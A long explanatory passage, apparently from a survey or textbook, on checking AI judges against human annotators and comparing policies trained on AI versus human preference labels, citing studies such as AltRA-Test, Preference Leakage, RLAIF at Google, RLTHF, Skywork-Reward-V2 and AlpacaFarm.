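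The judge's 4-point lead over Ann on 100 pairs could easily be luck. But the judge is much cheaper than Ann, so the test subtracts an allowance, ε, from her score. With ε = 0.1, the test compares the judge's 82% with 68% for Ann. If the judge were actually 10 points worse than Ann, a result this good would occur only about 1.5% of the time, so we can say the judge beats her under this test. The test repeats this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests at once, and the judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

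Calderon and colleagues set the allowance at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, since experts cost the most. The test is therefore most lenient when a judge is compared with the best annotators. Given enough data, a judge could be nearly 20 points behind an expert and still pass. This may be a sensible way to decide how to spend money, but passing does not mean the judge is as good as an expert.

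They recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. In their own experiments, six models from the GPT-4o generation labelled ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some kind of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, in which experts compare two chatbot conversations, so it's also the dataset most like preference labelling. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority choice on 68% of the items, and two experts agreed with each other on 66%, yet in the main experiment GPT-4o did not beat any of the three. (Matching a majority is easier than matching one person, so the two percentages flatter the model.)

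A passing result on a whole task can also hide failures on parts of it. On a task that involved describing photographs of skin lesions, the models passed the questions about colour but struggled with those about asymmetry and irregular borders.

These models are now out of date, and the test has the practical drawback that the same people must label all the items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement and tries newer judges. It draws three human labels for each item, computes Krippendorff's alpha, replaces one of the three labels with the judge's, and computes alpha again. It repeats this 300 times on resampled items. The judge passes if the swap raises disagreement (1 − alpha) by less than 10% in at least 95% of the repetitions. For example, if the human labels have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so the swap may lower alpha to about 0.56.

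Omar and colleagues tested 18 judges, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 20 datasets. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. Using the best of up to five prompting methods for each judge raised the number to 95, although picking the best result afterwards favours the judge. In 49 of the 71 passes, replacing a person with the judge increased agreement, so judges do exceed the supposed ceiling in practice.

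Better models helped a lot, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. The task also mattered. With the default prompt, every judge passed on sentiment in restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness. The people who labeled that dataset had an alpha of 0.90, and swapping in even the best judge lowered it to 0.61.

There is some evidence that the test measures the right thing. On one image dataset with known correct answers, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

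The test is often unreliable for preference labels. In most of the datasets where people chose between generated outputs, human alpha was below 0.2. Omar and colleagues advise against relying on the test at that level, because a judge that answers at random can start to pass once human alpha drops below 0.1. When annotators hardly agree, there is little consensus for a judge to match. The company would do better to rewrite its instructions, or ask a narrower question than "which is better?", before it tests any judge. About 100 items are usually enough to see whether a judge passes, so repeating the check is practical.

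### Biases behind a good agreement rate

The judge and the person agreed on 75% of the 200 pairs. In the 50 disagreements, the judge chose the longer answer 35 times and the person chose it 15 times. If the judge favoured longer answers no more than the person did, the disagreements should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur less than 1 time in 100. So the judge probably favours long answers, or something that tends to come with length, such as extra detail. Labelling more pairs would not average out this bias.

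The same table can test for other suspected biases if A is defined differently. For example, if A is the answer from a model in the judge's own family, the table shows whether the judge favours that family by picking A more often than people do.

*UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough measure of how accurately models judge answers from their own family. The researchers put questions about human rights to ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Fanar, a Qatari model. Two annotators divided the answers between them and labelled each one by whether it was in line with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A model from each of the four families then judged the same answers. On Grok's answers, the Grok judge did slightly worse than the ChatGPT and Gemini judges, scoring 0.879 on weighted F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, compared with 0.906 and 0.889. There was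 hardly any difference on Gemini's answers, where the Gemini judge scored 0.879 and the other two scored 0.884 and 0.882. However, these judges were applying a written standard, and a judge asked only which answer it prefers may be more likely to favour its own family.

A judge can also favour a model from another family if that model was trained on the judge's answers. This is quite common, since a team may use one strong model both to write example answers for training and to judge the results. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that each judge was clearly biased toward its "student", the model trained on its data. The bias was stronger for smaller students and on certain kinds of question, and it was especially hard to detect on subjective questions.

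For our customer-service company, the danger depends on where the answers come from. If the chatbot under training wrote both answers in a pair, the judge can't favor one model over another, but it may still favor the answer that sounds more like its own. If the pairs mix answers from different models, the labels could push the chatbot toward the judge's student regardless of quality. The company could have a second judge from an unrelated family label the same sample and see whether the student's share of wins falls. Only the human labels can show which judge's choices are closer to what people want.

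### Reading the disagreements

Judges and people often struggle with different cases, and averages do not show this. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, studied 1,600 machine-written news summaries that eight people had rated from 1 to 5 for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency with the source article. They had 17 small open models rate the same summaries. Then, separately for the people and the models, they fitted a formula that predicts how likely a rating of c + 1 is compared with a rating of c:

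log(P(c + 1) / P(c)) = summary's quality − rater's strictness − criterion's strictness − threshold between c and c + 1

A rating could be low because the summary is poor or because the rater is strict, and the formula accounts for both. Cong and colleagues were interested in the part of a rating that neither factor explained. They called a case hard for a group if that group's ratings differed from the formula's predictions by more than the group's median difference.

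The models found consistency with the source hard to judge in 74.7% of cases, compared with 50.8% for people. People had more difficulty with coherence, which they found hard in 57.3% of cases, compared with 34.8% for the models. When Cong and colleagues compared only the larger models with only the expert raters, the rank correlation between the two groups' estimates of summary quality rose from 0.37 to 0.69, but the correlation between the cases they found hard was still only 0.09.

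Agreement between the model's labels and people's should be calculated separately for different kinds of error. If a chatbot tells customers about refund deadlines, the company should know how well the model judging its answers detects wrong deadlines, since good agreement on tone won't make up for missing them.

Individual cases can be even more informative. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes judges that assessed contracts and code for commercial use. One program kept claiming memory without releasing it, so it would crash under heavy use. The judge praised its conventional naming and gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it a 1. Another program had passwords written into its source code and silently discarded every error. The judge also gave this program a 4 and described its error handling as defensive. Telling this judge to look more carefully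 would probably not help, because its assessment already covered the relevant code and was wrong about it.

Sometimes the human label is wrong. In one of Wahi's contract datasets, a program that converted reviewers' comments into labels had marked some clauses as acceptable even though the comments described a violation. A model that correctly flagged such a clause was then scored as wrong. Reading the disagreements reveals errors like this, which someone looking only at the agreement percentage would blame on the model.

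### Consistency is not accuracy

Asking a judge model the same question several times is cheaper than collecting human labels, but it only measures how consistent the judge is, and a consistent judge can still be wrong.

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Nine people scored the same answers.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
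|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with people's average score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from people's score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average score above people's | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

The more consistent judge was worse on every comparison with people. It was reliably too generous.

The nine people's ratings had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, which is very high for ratings of text, so the judges' poor results probably do not come from an unclear task. The answers came from GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards, and neither judge is large, so the figures may not carry over to the judges developers would use today. But the basic problem does not depend on size, because any model that always outputs its most probable answer will repeat that answer when given the same prompt. Cong and colleagues ran their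 judges this way, so asking them the same question twice would have given no new information.

### Tuning the judge

If the judge does badly, the natural next step is to rewrite its prompt and try again. The labels the company collected for the check then serve as training data for the prompt, so they are no longer a fair test.

Wahi tuned a judge that rated the quality of code from 1 to 5. On the 15 directories of code used for tuning, the judge gave the same rating as people 80% of the time. With the same prompt, it did so 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 code repositories.

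In whole numbers, that is 12 matches out of 15 and 28 out of 54. If the 15 are among the 54 and the same 12 still matched, the judge matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Even without tuning, 12 out of 15 is weak evidence, because it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 52% to 96%. Tuning weakens the evidence further. A judge with a true rate of 52% would get at least 12 out of 15 about 1 time in 40, but someone who tries ten prompts that each give that true rate and keeps the best has a better than 1 in 5 chance of seeing a score that high, if the results are independent.

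Two details complicate the comparison. An exact match on a five-point scale is a strict standard, since a 3 instead of a 4 counts as a miss. Also, senior engineers had rated only 15 of the 54 repositories, and the labels for the other 39 came from another model, which Wahi had tuned until its ratings were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average. Part of the drop may therefore come from disagreement between two models.

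Over four rounds of rewriting the rubric, Wahi tightened the definitions, capped the score for certain known defects and added verification steps, but agreement on the full set fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. The judge had been writing its reasons after its score, so they could only justify a number it had already given. When Wahi left the rubric unchanged and had the judge write its reasons first, agreement rose to 51.9%.

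The usual protection is to split the human labels before starting, tune on one part and test once on the other. This works only if the test part is big enough. Wahi tuned the prompt of a contract-editing model on 81 of 100 contract cases. Results rose by 11.1 points on those cases and by 10.5 on the 19 held back, which suggests a real improvement. Most of the other held-back sets had only four to eight cases, so a single case could move the result by 12 to 25 points.

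Tuning can work well with more data. Janusko and colleagues used 9,615 rated replies to train a soft prompt, a string of 32 numerical vectors placed before the judge's written instructions, without changing the judge itself. On 1,941 other replies, soft prompts improved agreement with the annotators over the short rubric for all four models tested and all three qualities rated. With its soft prompts, Qwen 3.5 9B agreed with the annotators better than GPT-5.6 Terra, a much stronger model, did with the short rubric.

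Agreement can also decline later without any change to the judge. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, call this judge drift. It happens when the cases change and the judge's prompt no longer suits them. They simulated this shift in shopping chatbot conversations and found that retuning the prompt could restore the judge's accuracy, but the best tuning method and schedule varied across settings. They also assumed that fresh human ratings were always available, which is rarely true outside an experiment. Reinforcement learning changes the answers too, so a company that checks its judge before training should budget for checking it again on answers from partway through training.

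### Whose preferences the labels should match

The comparisons so far treat one group of people's labels as correct. Another group might have produced different labels, so a judge that matches the first group's labels could fail to match the second group's.

Suppose 70% of the company's customers always prefer the short answer in a pair and 30% always prefer the detailed one. Two customers picked at random agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A judge that always chooses the short answer agrees with a random customer 70% of the time. Like the perfect judge in the earlier example, it agrees with customers more often than they agree with each other, yet it disagrees with 30% of them on every pair. The company can't tell from the agreement rates alone whether its judge avoids people's mistakes or ignores a minority.

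Omar and colleagues simulated a similar situation with a larger and a smaller group of annotators, where each group had its own correct answers. Judges that followed the larger group usually passed the test. Judges that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool.

They suggest two remedies. If the company knows each annotator's group, it can run the test separately for each group and require the judge to pass in all of them. This takes at least three labels per item from every group, so two groups of customers and 200 pairs would need 1,200 labels, or about $800 at the earlier price. If the company doesn't know the groups, it can use a stricter version of the test that also fails a judge for raising agreement too much, because labels that are more uniform than people's hide real differences between people.

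Prompting a model to answer as a member of a particular group, such as elderly customers, would not avoid this expense. A team would still need labels from elderly customers to find out how accurate the imitation is, using the same test.

Who does the labelling matters even more on contested moral questions. Raad and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini whether police should patrol certain neighbourhoods more heavily because of crime statistics. All three answered yes, and the annotators marked all three answers as contrary to the Universal Declaration. Many members of the public would presumably also have answered yes, so a judge that matched the annotators would be a poor guide to public opinion.

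The two people who wrote the questions also set the standard. When they checked a sample of 270 of each other's labels, they agreed on 81.9%. This is good evidence that they read the Declaration in much the same way, but not that lawyers or citizens in other countries would read it that way.

With detailed instructions, the judges GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast each agreed with the annotators on about 89% of the clear cases. A judge that always answered "aligned" would have agreed on 67%. These percentages exclude answers that the annotators had called partially aligned, such as those that affirmed a right and then supported a policy that undermined it.

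Raad and colleagues gave the judges 711 of these borderline answers and required them to label each one "aligned" or "misaligned". A judge's score is the percentage it called aligned minus the percentage it called misaligned, so a positive score means leniency. GPT-4o mini scored −24.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash −10.0, Grok 4.1 Fast +5.8 and Fanar +81.6. Adding four solved examples to the prompt moved Fanar down to +52.2 and GPT-4o mini up to −17.9, but the order of the four judges stayed the same.

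The study can't establish that culture explains Fanar's score, although Fanar was the only one of the four models built in Qatar. Fanar may simply have been bad at the task. Even with the solved examples, it missed more than half of the clear violations that it judged, and its safety filter stopped it from judging many answers.

The gap between GPT-4o mini and Grok is harder to dismiss because they were about equally accurate on clear cases. GPT-4o mini called 62% of the borderline answers misaligned, while Grok called about 47% misaligned. A company choosing between them by agreement rate would see almost no difference, but its choice would affect how strictly its chatbot learned to treat the questions that divide people most.

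## Training on AI labels compared with training on human labels

The most direct way to measure how much a judge's mistakes harm the trained model is to train one copy of a policy on AI labels and another on human labels, then ask people which copy gives better answers. Lee and colleagues did this in 2023 with the PaLM 2 labels described earlier.

### The comparison at Google

Every policy started from PaLM 2 Extra-Small, fine-tuned on Reddit summaries for the summarization task and on following instructions for the dialogue tasks. These fine-tuned models also served as the baselines. For each task, Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on labels from PaLM 2 Large and another on the human labels that came with the dataset, then trained a policy against each. The human labels covered about 92,000 pairs of summaries and more than 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies for each of the two dialogue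 tasks.

Evaluators saw a prompt with answers from several policies and ranked them from best to worst, without ties. Three people judged each of about 2,000 sets of answers. The rankings gave these win rates:

| | Summaries | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against baseline | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels against baseline | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 52% |

For harmlessness, evaluators rated each reply on its own, because many replies were equally safe and so hard to rank. They judged 88% of replies from the policy trained on AI labels to be harmless, compared with 76% from the policy trained on human labels and 64% from the baseline.

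Lee and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between policies trained on AI labels and those trained on human labels, on either summaries or helpfulness, but one policy could still be slightly better. If one comparison used 500 of the sets, for example, its margin of error could be as much as 4 points either way.

Training on AI labels did significantly better on harmlessness, although the judge had agreed with the human labels on only about 70% of those pairs. Perhaps the human labels were inconsistent, since a reward model trained on them predicted only 72.1% of other human labels correctly. The harmless rate doesn't measure usefulness. A chatbot that refused every request would presumably score close to 100%, so this result doesn't show which chatbot people would rather use.

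Without the human evaluation, Lee and colleagues might have concluded that human labels were better. On pairs kept out of training, reward models trained on human labels picked the answer people preferred more often than those trained on AI labels, by 79.3% to 74.2% on summaries, 76.0% to 67.8% on helpfulness and 72.1% to 69.7% on harmlessness. This test favors human labels, because the same group of raters produced both the training labels and the test labels. In the human evaluation, the policies trained on AI labels did just as well on two tasks and better on the third.

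The same test also misranked two sets of AI labels for summaries. A reward model trained on labels from the short instruction scored 77.9%, while one trained on labels from the long instruction with reasoning scored 74.2%. After reinforcement learning, however, people preferred the policy from the second set. The judge's labels in that set also agreed with people more often, so agreement was the better guide in this case, but one pair of policies is too few to establish a rule.

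### How much of the gain was length

Policies trained on either kind of label wrote longer summaries than the baseline, averaging 164 characters with AI labels and 161 with human labels, compared with 132 for the baseline. People often prefer longer answers, so Lee and colleagues estimated what the win rates would have been at equal length. They fitted a formula that predicts whether an answer wins from the ratio of its length to the other answer's length, then used the prediction for a ratio of 1.

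After the correction, the win rates against the baseline on summaries fell to 59% for the AI-label policy and 61% for the human-label policy, erasing more than half of the apparent gain. The AI-label policy's win rate against the human-label policy fell from 50% to 47%. On helpfulness, both policies beat the baseline 61% of the time, and neither beat the other.

This correction is rough. A longer summary may win because it includes something important, and the correction then removes a real improvement along with the padding. But it affected the two policies about equally, so the finding that AI and human labels gave similar results is more reliable than the finding that either gave a large gain. Lee and colleagues also tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, where neither policy meaningfully improved on the baseline after the correction.

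Policies with similar win rates can also have different faults. Lee and colleagues read the summaries and noticed that the human-label policy sometimes invented details, such as an age of 20 for a poster who hadn't given one. The AI-label policy sometimes wrote run-on sentences, and it ended several summaries with "How do I get over this?" when the poster hadn't asked that. A blind check of 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence, but a sample that small could easily fail to reveal one.

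### Judges no larger than the policy

When the policy was trained with PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the judge, people preferred its summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% with PaLM 2 Large. At equal length, both figures were 59%.

This is surprising, since the small judge had agreed with people on only 62.7% of summary pairs. The Bradley-Terry formula helps explain this. Suppose one answer in each pair is better, and a judge picks it 63% of the time, with random mistakes. After enough labels, the reward model scores the better answer log(0.63 / 0.37) = 0.53 points higher. A judge that was right 80% of the time would produce a gap of 1.39 points. The weaker judge's gap is still positive, so reinforcement learning still pushes the policy toward better answers. But if the judge usually picks the worse answer for some kind of prompt, the gap for those prompts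 is negative, and more labels only make the reward model learn the error more reliably.

Direct scoring, in which the small judge rates every new answer without a reward model, did better still. The resulting policy beat the baseline 74% of the time on summaries (65% at equal length) and 66% on helpfulness. On summaries, it also beat the policy trained with the same judge and a reward model 60% of the time.

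The experiments don't show what happens with larger policies and harder tasks. Reddit summaries are short, most people can judge them, and the Extra-Small policy had plenty of room to improve. Current judges should give better labels, but current policies make subtler mistakes, and we can't tell from the 2023 results which effect is larger.

### Copying the stronger model's answers

A team with access to a strong model can use it to judge answers, or to write answers that a small model is then fine-tuned to imitate. Sharma, Keh and colleagues at Stanford and the Toyota Research Institute compared the two uses in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024).

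Open-source developers commonly fine-tuned a model on answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained it on preference labels from GPT-4, a stronger model. Sharma and colleagues reproduced this procedure with several base models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi. They used about 46,000 instructions from ShareGPT, a public dataset whose example answers come from GPT-3.5. They fine-tuned each model on the answers to only 10% of the instructions, because further examples added little. For each of the remaining instructions, GPT-4 compared an answer from GPT-3.5 with one from the fine-tuned model. They then trained the fine-tuned model on these labels with direct preference optimisation.

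GPT-4 also judged the finished models, comparing their answers to 805 new instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. It used the same prompt as in training, which should favour a policy trained on GPT-4's preferences.

The AI feedback raised the win rate by more than 10 points, except for Llama 7B, which gained much less. But fine-tuning the same base models on answers written by GPT-4, without any preference labels, worked as well or better. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 both write the examples and judge the pairs, the feedback added little or nothing to fine-tuning on the examples alone, and the same was true with Claude in both roles. Most of the benefit of AI feedback had come from using a judge that was stronger than the model that wrote the examples.

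Feedback has a limitation that imitation doesn't, because it can only reinforce answers that occur in the comparisons. In the standard theory of reinforcement learning with a drift penalty β, the best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(reward / β)

In an invented example, a model gives a poor answer to a prompt 90% of the time, a decent one 9.9% of the time and an excellent one 0.1% of the time. The rewards for these answers are 0, 0.2 and 0.4. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the probabilities by 1, 7.4 and 54.6, then rescales them. The trained model gives the poor answer 53% of the time, the decent one 43% and the excellent one 3%, for an average reward of 0.10. A stronger model that gives the decent and excellent answers half the time each averages 0.30, and a small model that imitates it perfectly matches that average.

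Halving β would raise the average reward from 0.10 to 0.24. But the policy would then depend heavily on the reward model's score for an answer that the model originally wrote once in a thousand attempts, so the reward model would have been trained on very few like it. Sharma and colleagues ran a larger simulation of this kind, with 100 possible answers and 500,000 samples, and imitation again did better.

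The simulation explains only part of the experimental results. It drew both answers in every pair from the weak model, but in the real experiments one came from the model that wrote the examples. When that model was GPT-4, the pairs contained excellent answers, and the feedback still added almost nothing. The base model may limit the gains in this case. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% when trained on comparisons that involved its own answers, and 68.5% with comparisons that involved Llama 7B's. Llama 7B reached only 45.0% with its own and 47.6% with Mistral's.

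All these win rates come from GPT-4 or Claude, and no people judged the answers. GPT-4 may have overrated the models that imitated it, as the judges in *Preference Leakage* did, and so made imitation look better than it was.

Feedback can also help without a stronger model. Lee and colleagues' small model improved when it was trained on its own judgements of how helpful its answers were. Copying those answers would have taught it very little, so it seems a model can sometimes recognise a better answer than the one it usually writes.

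Sharma and colleagues don't conclude that human feedback is unnecessary. People find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, and crowdworkers may lack the time or knowledge to write the detailed answers they would prefer to read. For a language model, comparing answers can take more computation than writing one, because it has to read two full answers before choosing but only the question before writing.

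### Sending some pairs to people

Simply pooling human and AI labels does not seem to help, though the two could complement each other. Lee and colleagues trained a summary policy on both, and it beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a policy trained on human labels alone in the same evaluation. The difference was not significant, and people liked the two policies equally.

A better use of a limited budget may be to have people label only the pairs that the judge probably got wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, developed a way to find these pairs at Microsoft. GPT-4o labels the whole dataset, and a reward model learns from its labels. The reward model then scores the same pairs again, and the team calculates

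gap = score of the answer GPT-4o chose − score of the answer it rejected

Training pushes up the gap between the reward model's scores for the chosen and rejected summaries in every pair, and the gap grows most easily when the label fits the pattern of the others. Suppose GPT-4o usually prefers summaries that mention the author's main problem, but for one post it chose a summary that leaves the problem out. The reward model has learned the usual pattern, so it may score the chosen summary below the rejected one, with a gap of −1.5. A low gap can mean that GPT-4o made a mistake or just that the pair is unusual.

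Xu and colleagues sort the pairs by gap. They keep GPT-4o's label where the gap is large and reverse it where the gap is strongly negative. People label pairs from the doubtful region next to the reversed ones. Xu and colleagues then train a new reward model on the AI labels that look most reliable and on the human labels, repeating the human labels four times each so that the AI labels don't outweigh them. They repeat this cycle on a working sample that is a quarter of the dataset. Each round adds human labels for 4% of the sample, or 1% of the whole dataset.

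With human labels for 6% of Anthropic's 161,000 dialogue pairs, or about 9,700 pairs, the reward model's accuracy on separate test pairs reached 89.6%, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o's own labels. At Lee and colleagues' price of 67 cents per label, labeling those pairs would cost about $6,500, instead of $108,000 for the full set. On summaries, human labels for 7% of the data raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%.

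The final reward model relabelled the full dataset, and Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model, on the result. They did the same with other sets of labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each policy with the fine-tuned model it started from:

| Source of the labels | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
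| GPT-4o, with people on selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only, after correction by a model | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| People only, as collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |

With about 4,000 test prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. On dialogue, selecting which pairs people labeled clearly worked better than using the same human effort on random pairs. There was less to gain on summaries, where GPT-4o's labels were already about as useful as people's.

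The "correction" in the fourth row makes the method look better than it might be in practice. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the labels already in the datasets, without collecting new ones, and reversed the labels that didn't match its predictions. These were 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels. They treated the resulting labels as correct, using them both as the "human" labels in their method and to measure accuracy. This removed most of the labels that were hard for a reward model to predict, so another reward model could more easily score around 90%. A company that hired annotators would get labels like those in the last row.

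The last row also fits Lee and colleagues' findings. Training on human labels as collected gave results no more than 2 points better than training on GPT-4o's labels on either task, although a model judged these results.

How a team uses human labels seems to matter as much as having them. One test started from labels by GPT-4o mini, then added human labels, repeated them, and removed doubtful AI labels. Over five rounds, this raised the reward model's accuracy on dialogue from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without any human labels, accuracy reached 75.7%. With human labels but neither of the other two steps, it reached only 75.8%.

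Selected labels can't also serve as the check on the judge described in the previous section, because the judge will do worse on pairs chosen for being doubtful than on the dataset as a whole. A team that wants both the selected labels and the check has to set aside a random sample as well.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) addresses the common situation in which a team has a few human labels and many more AI labels. It gives people and the AI judge separate probabilities of preferring an answer, and defines bias as any difference between the two. A method that treats both kinds of label as coming from one source doesn't account for this difference.

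### People with tools and models with examples

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) mixed human and AI labels on a much larger scale in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and trained a family of reward models on 26 million of them.

People checked a small portion of the pairs by hand. The team then tested its current reward model on these pairs and searched for similar unchecked ones, retrieving more where the model did worse. For each pair where the model preferred the wrong answer, the search returned eight similar pairs. Where the model gave the right answer a probability p above 0.5, the search returned 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up, so a probability of 0.6 led to four and 0.9 led to one. Several language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples. After eight rounds of this, the final and largest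 stage used only models.

To find out which part of the process mattered, Liu and colleagues trained reward models on data from a single round and averaged their scores on a set of benchmarks. When language models alone decided which labels to keep, the average score rose by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human checking raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar human-checked pairs raised the score by 0.9 points compared with their unaided labels. Much public preference data already comes from language models, so labels from another model may add little new information.

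Human labels also raised the score more when annotators had help. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised it from 71.0 to 71.4. The score reached 72.1 when annotators also had a language model's notes on the task and on what a good answer should contain. It reached 74.2 with the full procedure, which required annotators to check facts with a search engine and have a model run any code. They could also consult other language models but had to make the final choice themselves. Each group of labels came from a different set of answer pairs, and the choice of set alone could shift the score by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided annotators may not be real.

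These results suggest that a simple comparison of human labels with AI labels is misleading, because the best human labels came from people who used language models, and the AI labels improved when the models were given human examples. But the scores are for reward models, and Lee and colleagues' experience suggests that a more accurate reward model may not train a better policy. Liu and colleagues also found that raising a reward model's score on RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, from about 80 to above 90 did not reliably improve its scores on other benchmarks.

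### Recent models and specialist fields

Teams can now reuse reward models like these without collecting any labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a chatbot, uses no new human annotation. Its reward comes from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 version of Skywork-Reward-V2, with a penalty for long answers. *Rufus-Air* calls this step RLHF, although nobody judges the policy's answers during training. The policy still depends on human judgments because people helped produce the reward model, but another team collected those judgments earlier, about other models' answers.

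Recent work also shows how people's verdicts on a policy trained with automated rewards can differ from those of AI judges. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), four language models and a group of people compared such a policy with the model it started from, without knowing which was which. The majority verdicts were:

| | Trained policy better | Tie | Starting model better |
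|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 63.3% | 23.3% | 13.3% |
| People | 50.7% | 40.6% | 8.7% |

People saw no difference much more often than the language models did, but when they did choose, they preferred the trained policy about 85% of the time, compared with 83% for the language models. So the AI judges were right about the direction of the change but overstated how often people would notice it. The test was small and the people were not experts. It also included no policy trained on human labels, so it doesn't show whether human labels would have produced a larger improvement.

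Specialist fields are harder to evaluate because ordinary evaluators may not notice a wrong answer. Lee and colleagues advise extreme caution with AI feedback in medicine, law and employment, and say that labels from trained human experts should remain the standard in these fields. Their experiments included no specialist tasks.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compares reward models trained on scientists' ratings of AI-written hypotheses with AI judges and existing reward models. The test uses held-out ratings and counts how often each model picks the hypothesis that scientists rated higher. It leaves out ties, so it doesn't penalize a judge for scoring equally good hypotheses very differently. The reward models trained on scientists' ratings also have the same advantage as Lee and colleagues' human-label reward models, because their training and test labels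 come from the same kind of rater. To find out whether expert labels lead to better hypotheses, researchers would need to train a policy on each kind of label and have scientists judge the hypotheses each policy writes.

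## Testing training methods on simulated raters

A researcher with a new training method wants to know whether it would beat existing methods on human labels. Testing this directly means paying people to label the training pairs and judge the trained models for every variation of the method. Simulated raters make these experiments affordable. As in Nguyen and colleagues' translation experiments, the experiment has to give the same result as it would with people, even if the trained models aren't good.

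A simulator used to test training methods has to reproduce people's inconsistency as well as their preferences. A method that works well only when the labels contain almost no mistakes would do well in an experiment with a perfectly consistent simulated rater, but fail on labels from crowdworkers, who often disagree with one another and with themselves.

### How AlpacaFarm imitates a group of raters

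Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a simulator for this purpose in *AlpacaFarm*. Its 13 annotators are OpenAI models with different prompts. Five use GPT-4, four use ChatGPT and four use an older model called Davinci003. The prompts contain different solved examples and ask for the answer in different formats, and two of the GPT-4 annotators have instructions to prefer long or short answers. All 13 run with a lot of randomness, so the same annotator can choose differently when it judges the same pair again.

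For training, Dubois and colleagues also flip 25% of the labels at random. If an annotator agrees with people on a share *a* of the pairs, a label still matches after this step if it matched before and wasn't flipped, or if it didn't match and was:

0.75a + 0.25(1 − a) = 0.25 + 0.5a

An agreement rate of 65% therefore falls to 57.5%. The flips make the labels less reliable without favouring any kind of answer. If the annotators would choose answer A 80% of the time, the flips reduce that to 65%, so A is still the majority choice.

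In practice, the researchers replaced half of the labels with coin tosses. This has the same effect, because half of the tosses match the original label, and it cuts the cost of a thousand training labels from $12 to $6. A thousand human labels cost $300.

The researchers also collected human labels to check the simulator. They tested 34 crowdworkers on 25 comparisons and hired the 16 who agreed with the researchers' choices more than 70% of the time. Labelling 10,000 pairs cost $3,000, and having people judge one finished model on 805 instructions cost $242. The researchers later dropped a worker who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time. That worker may have been answering at random, but removing people for disagreeing with GPT-4 also makes the human data look more like GPT-4's.

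Without the random flips, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority vote of three people on 65% of pairs, and a fourth person agreed with it on 66%. A single GPT-4 prompt reached 68%, so by agreement rate alone it would be the better simulator.

However, single GPT-4 judges were much too consistent. Dubois and colleagues measured how often a label differed from the majority of three other labels from the same source. This happened 35% of the time for people, but only 10% of the time for the GPT-4 judge they studied most closely. For the 13 annotators together, the rate was 26% without the flips and 43% with them, so the human rate fell between the two.

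### Whether the methods rank the same

The main test ran the same methods twice, once with simulated raters labeling the data and judging the results, and once with people doing both. Every method started from LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta, fine-tuned on 10,000 example answers.

PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Best-of-1,024 leaves the model as it is, but has it write 1,024 answers to each instruction and returns the one with the highest reward-model score. Expert iteration fine-tunes the model on answers selected in this way. The simplest method skips the reward model and fine-tunes on the winning answer from each labelled pair. The win rates, measured against Davinci003, were:

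| | Simulated raters | People |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuned on 52,000 examples, no preference labels | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Starting model (10,000 examples) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuned on winning answers | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The two columns give the same order except for one swap, so their rank correlation is 0.94, where 1 would mean identical orders. With six models, a match this close would occur by chance less than 1 time in 100. Adding four models that the researchers had not trained, including GPT-4 and the original LLaMA 7B, raises the correlation to 0.98. This figure is less impressive than it looks, because almost any judge would rank GPT-4 above the original LLaMA.

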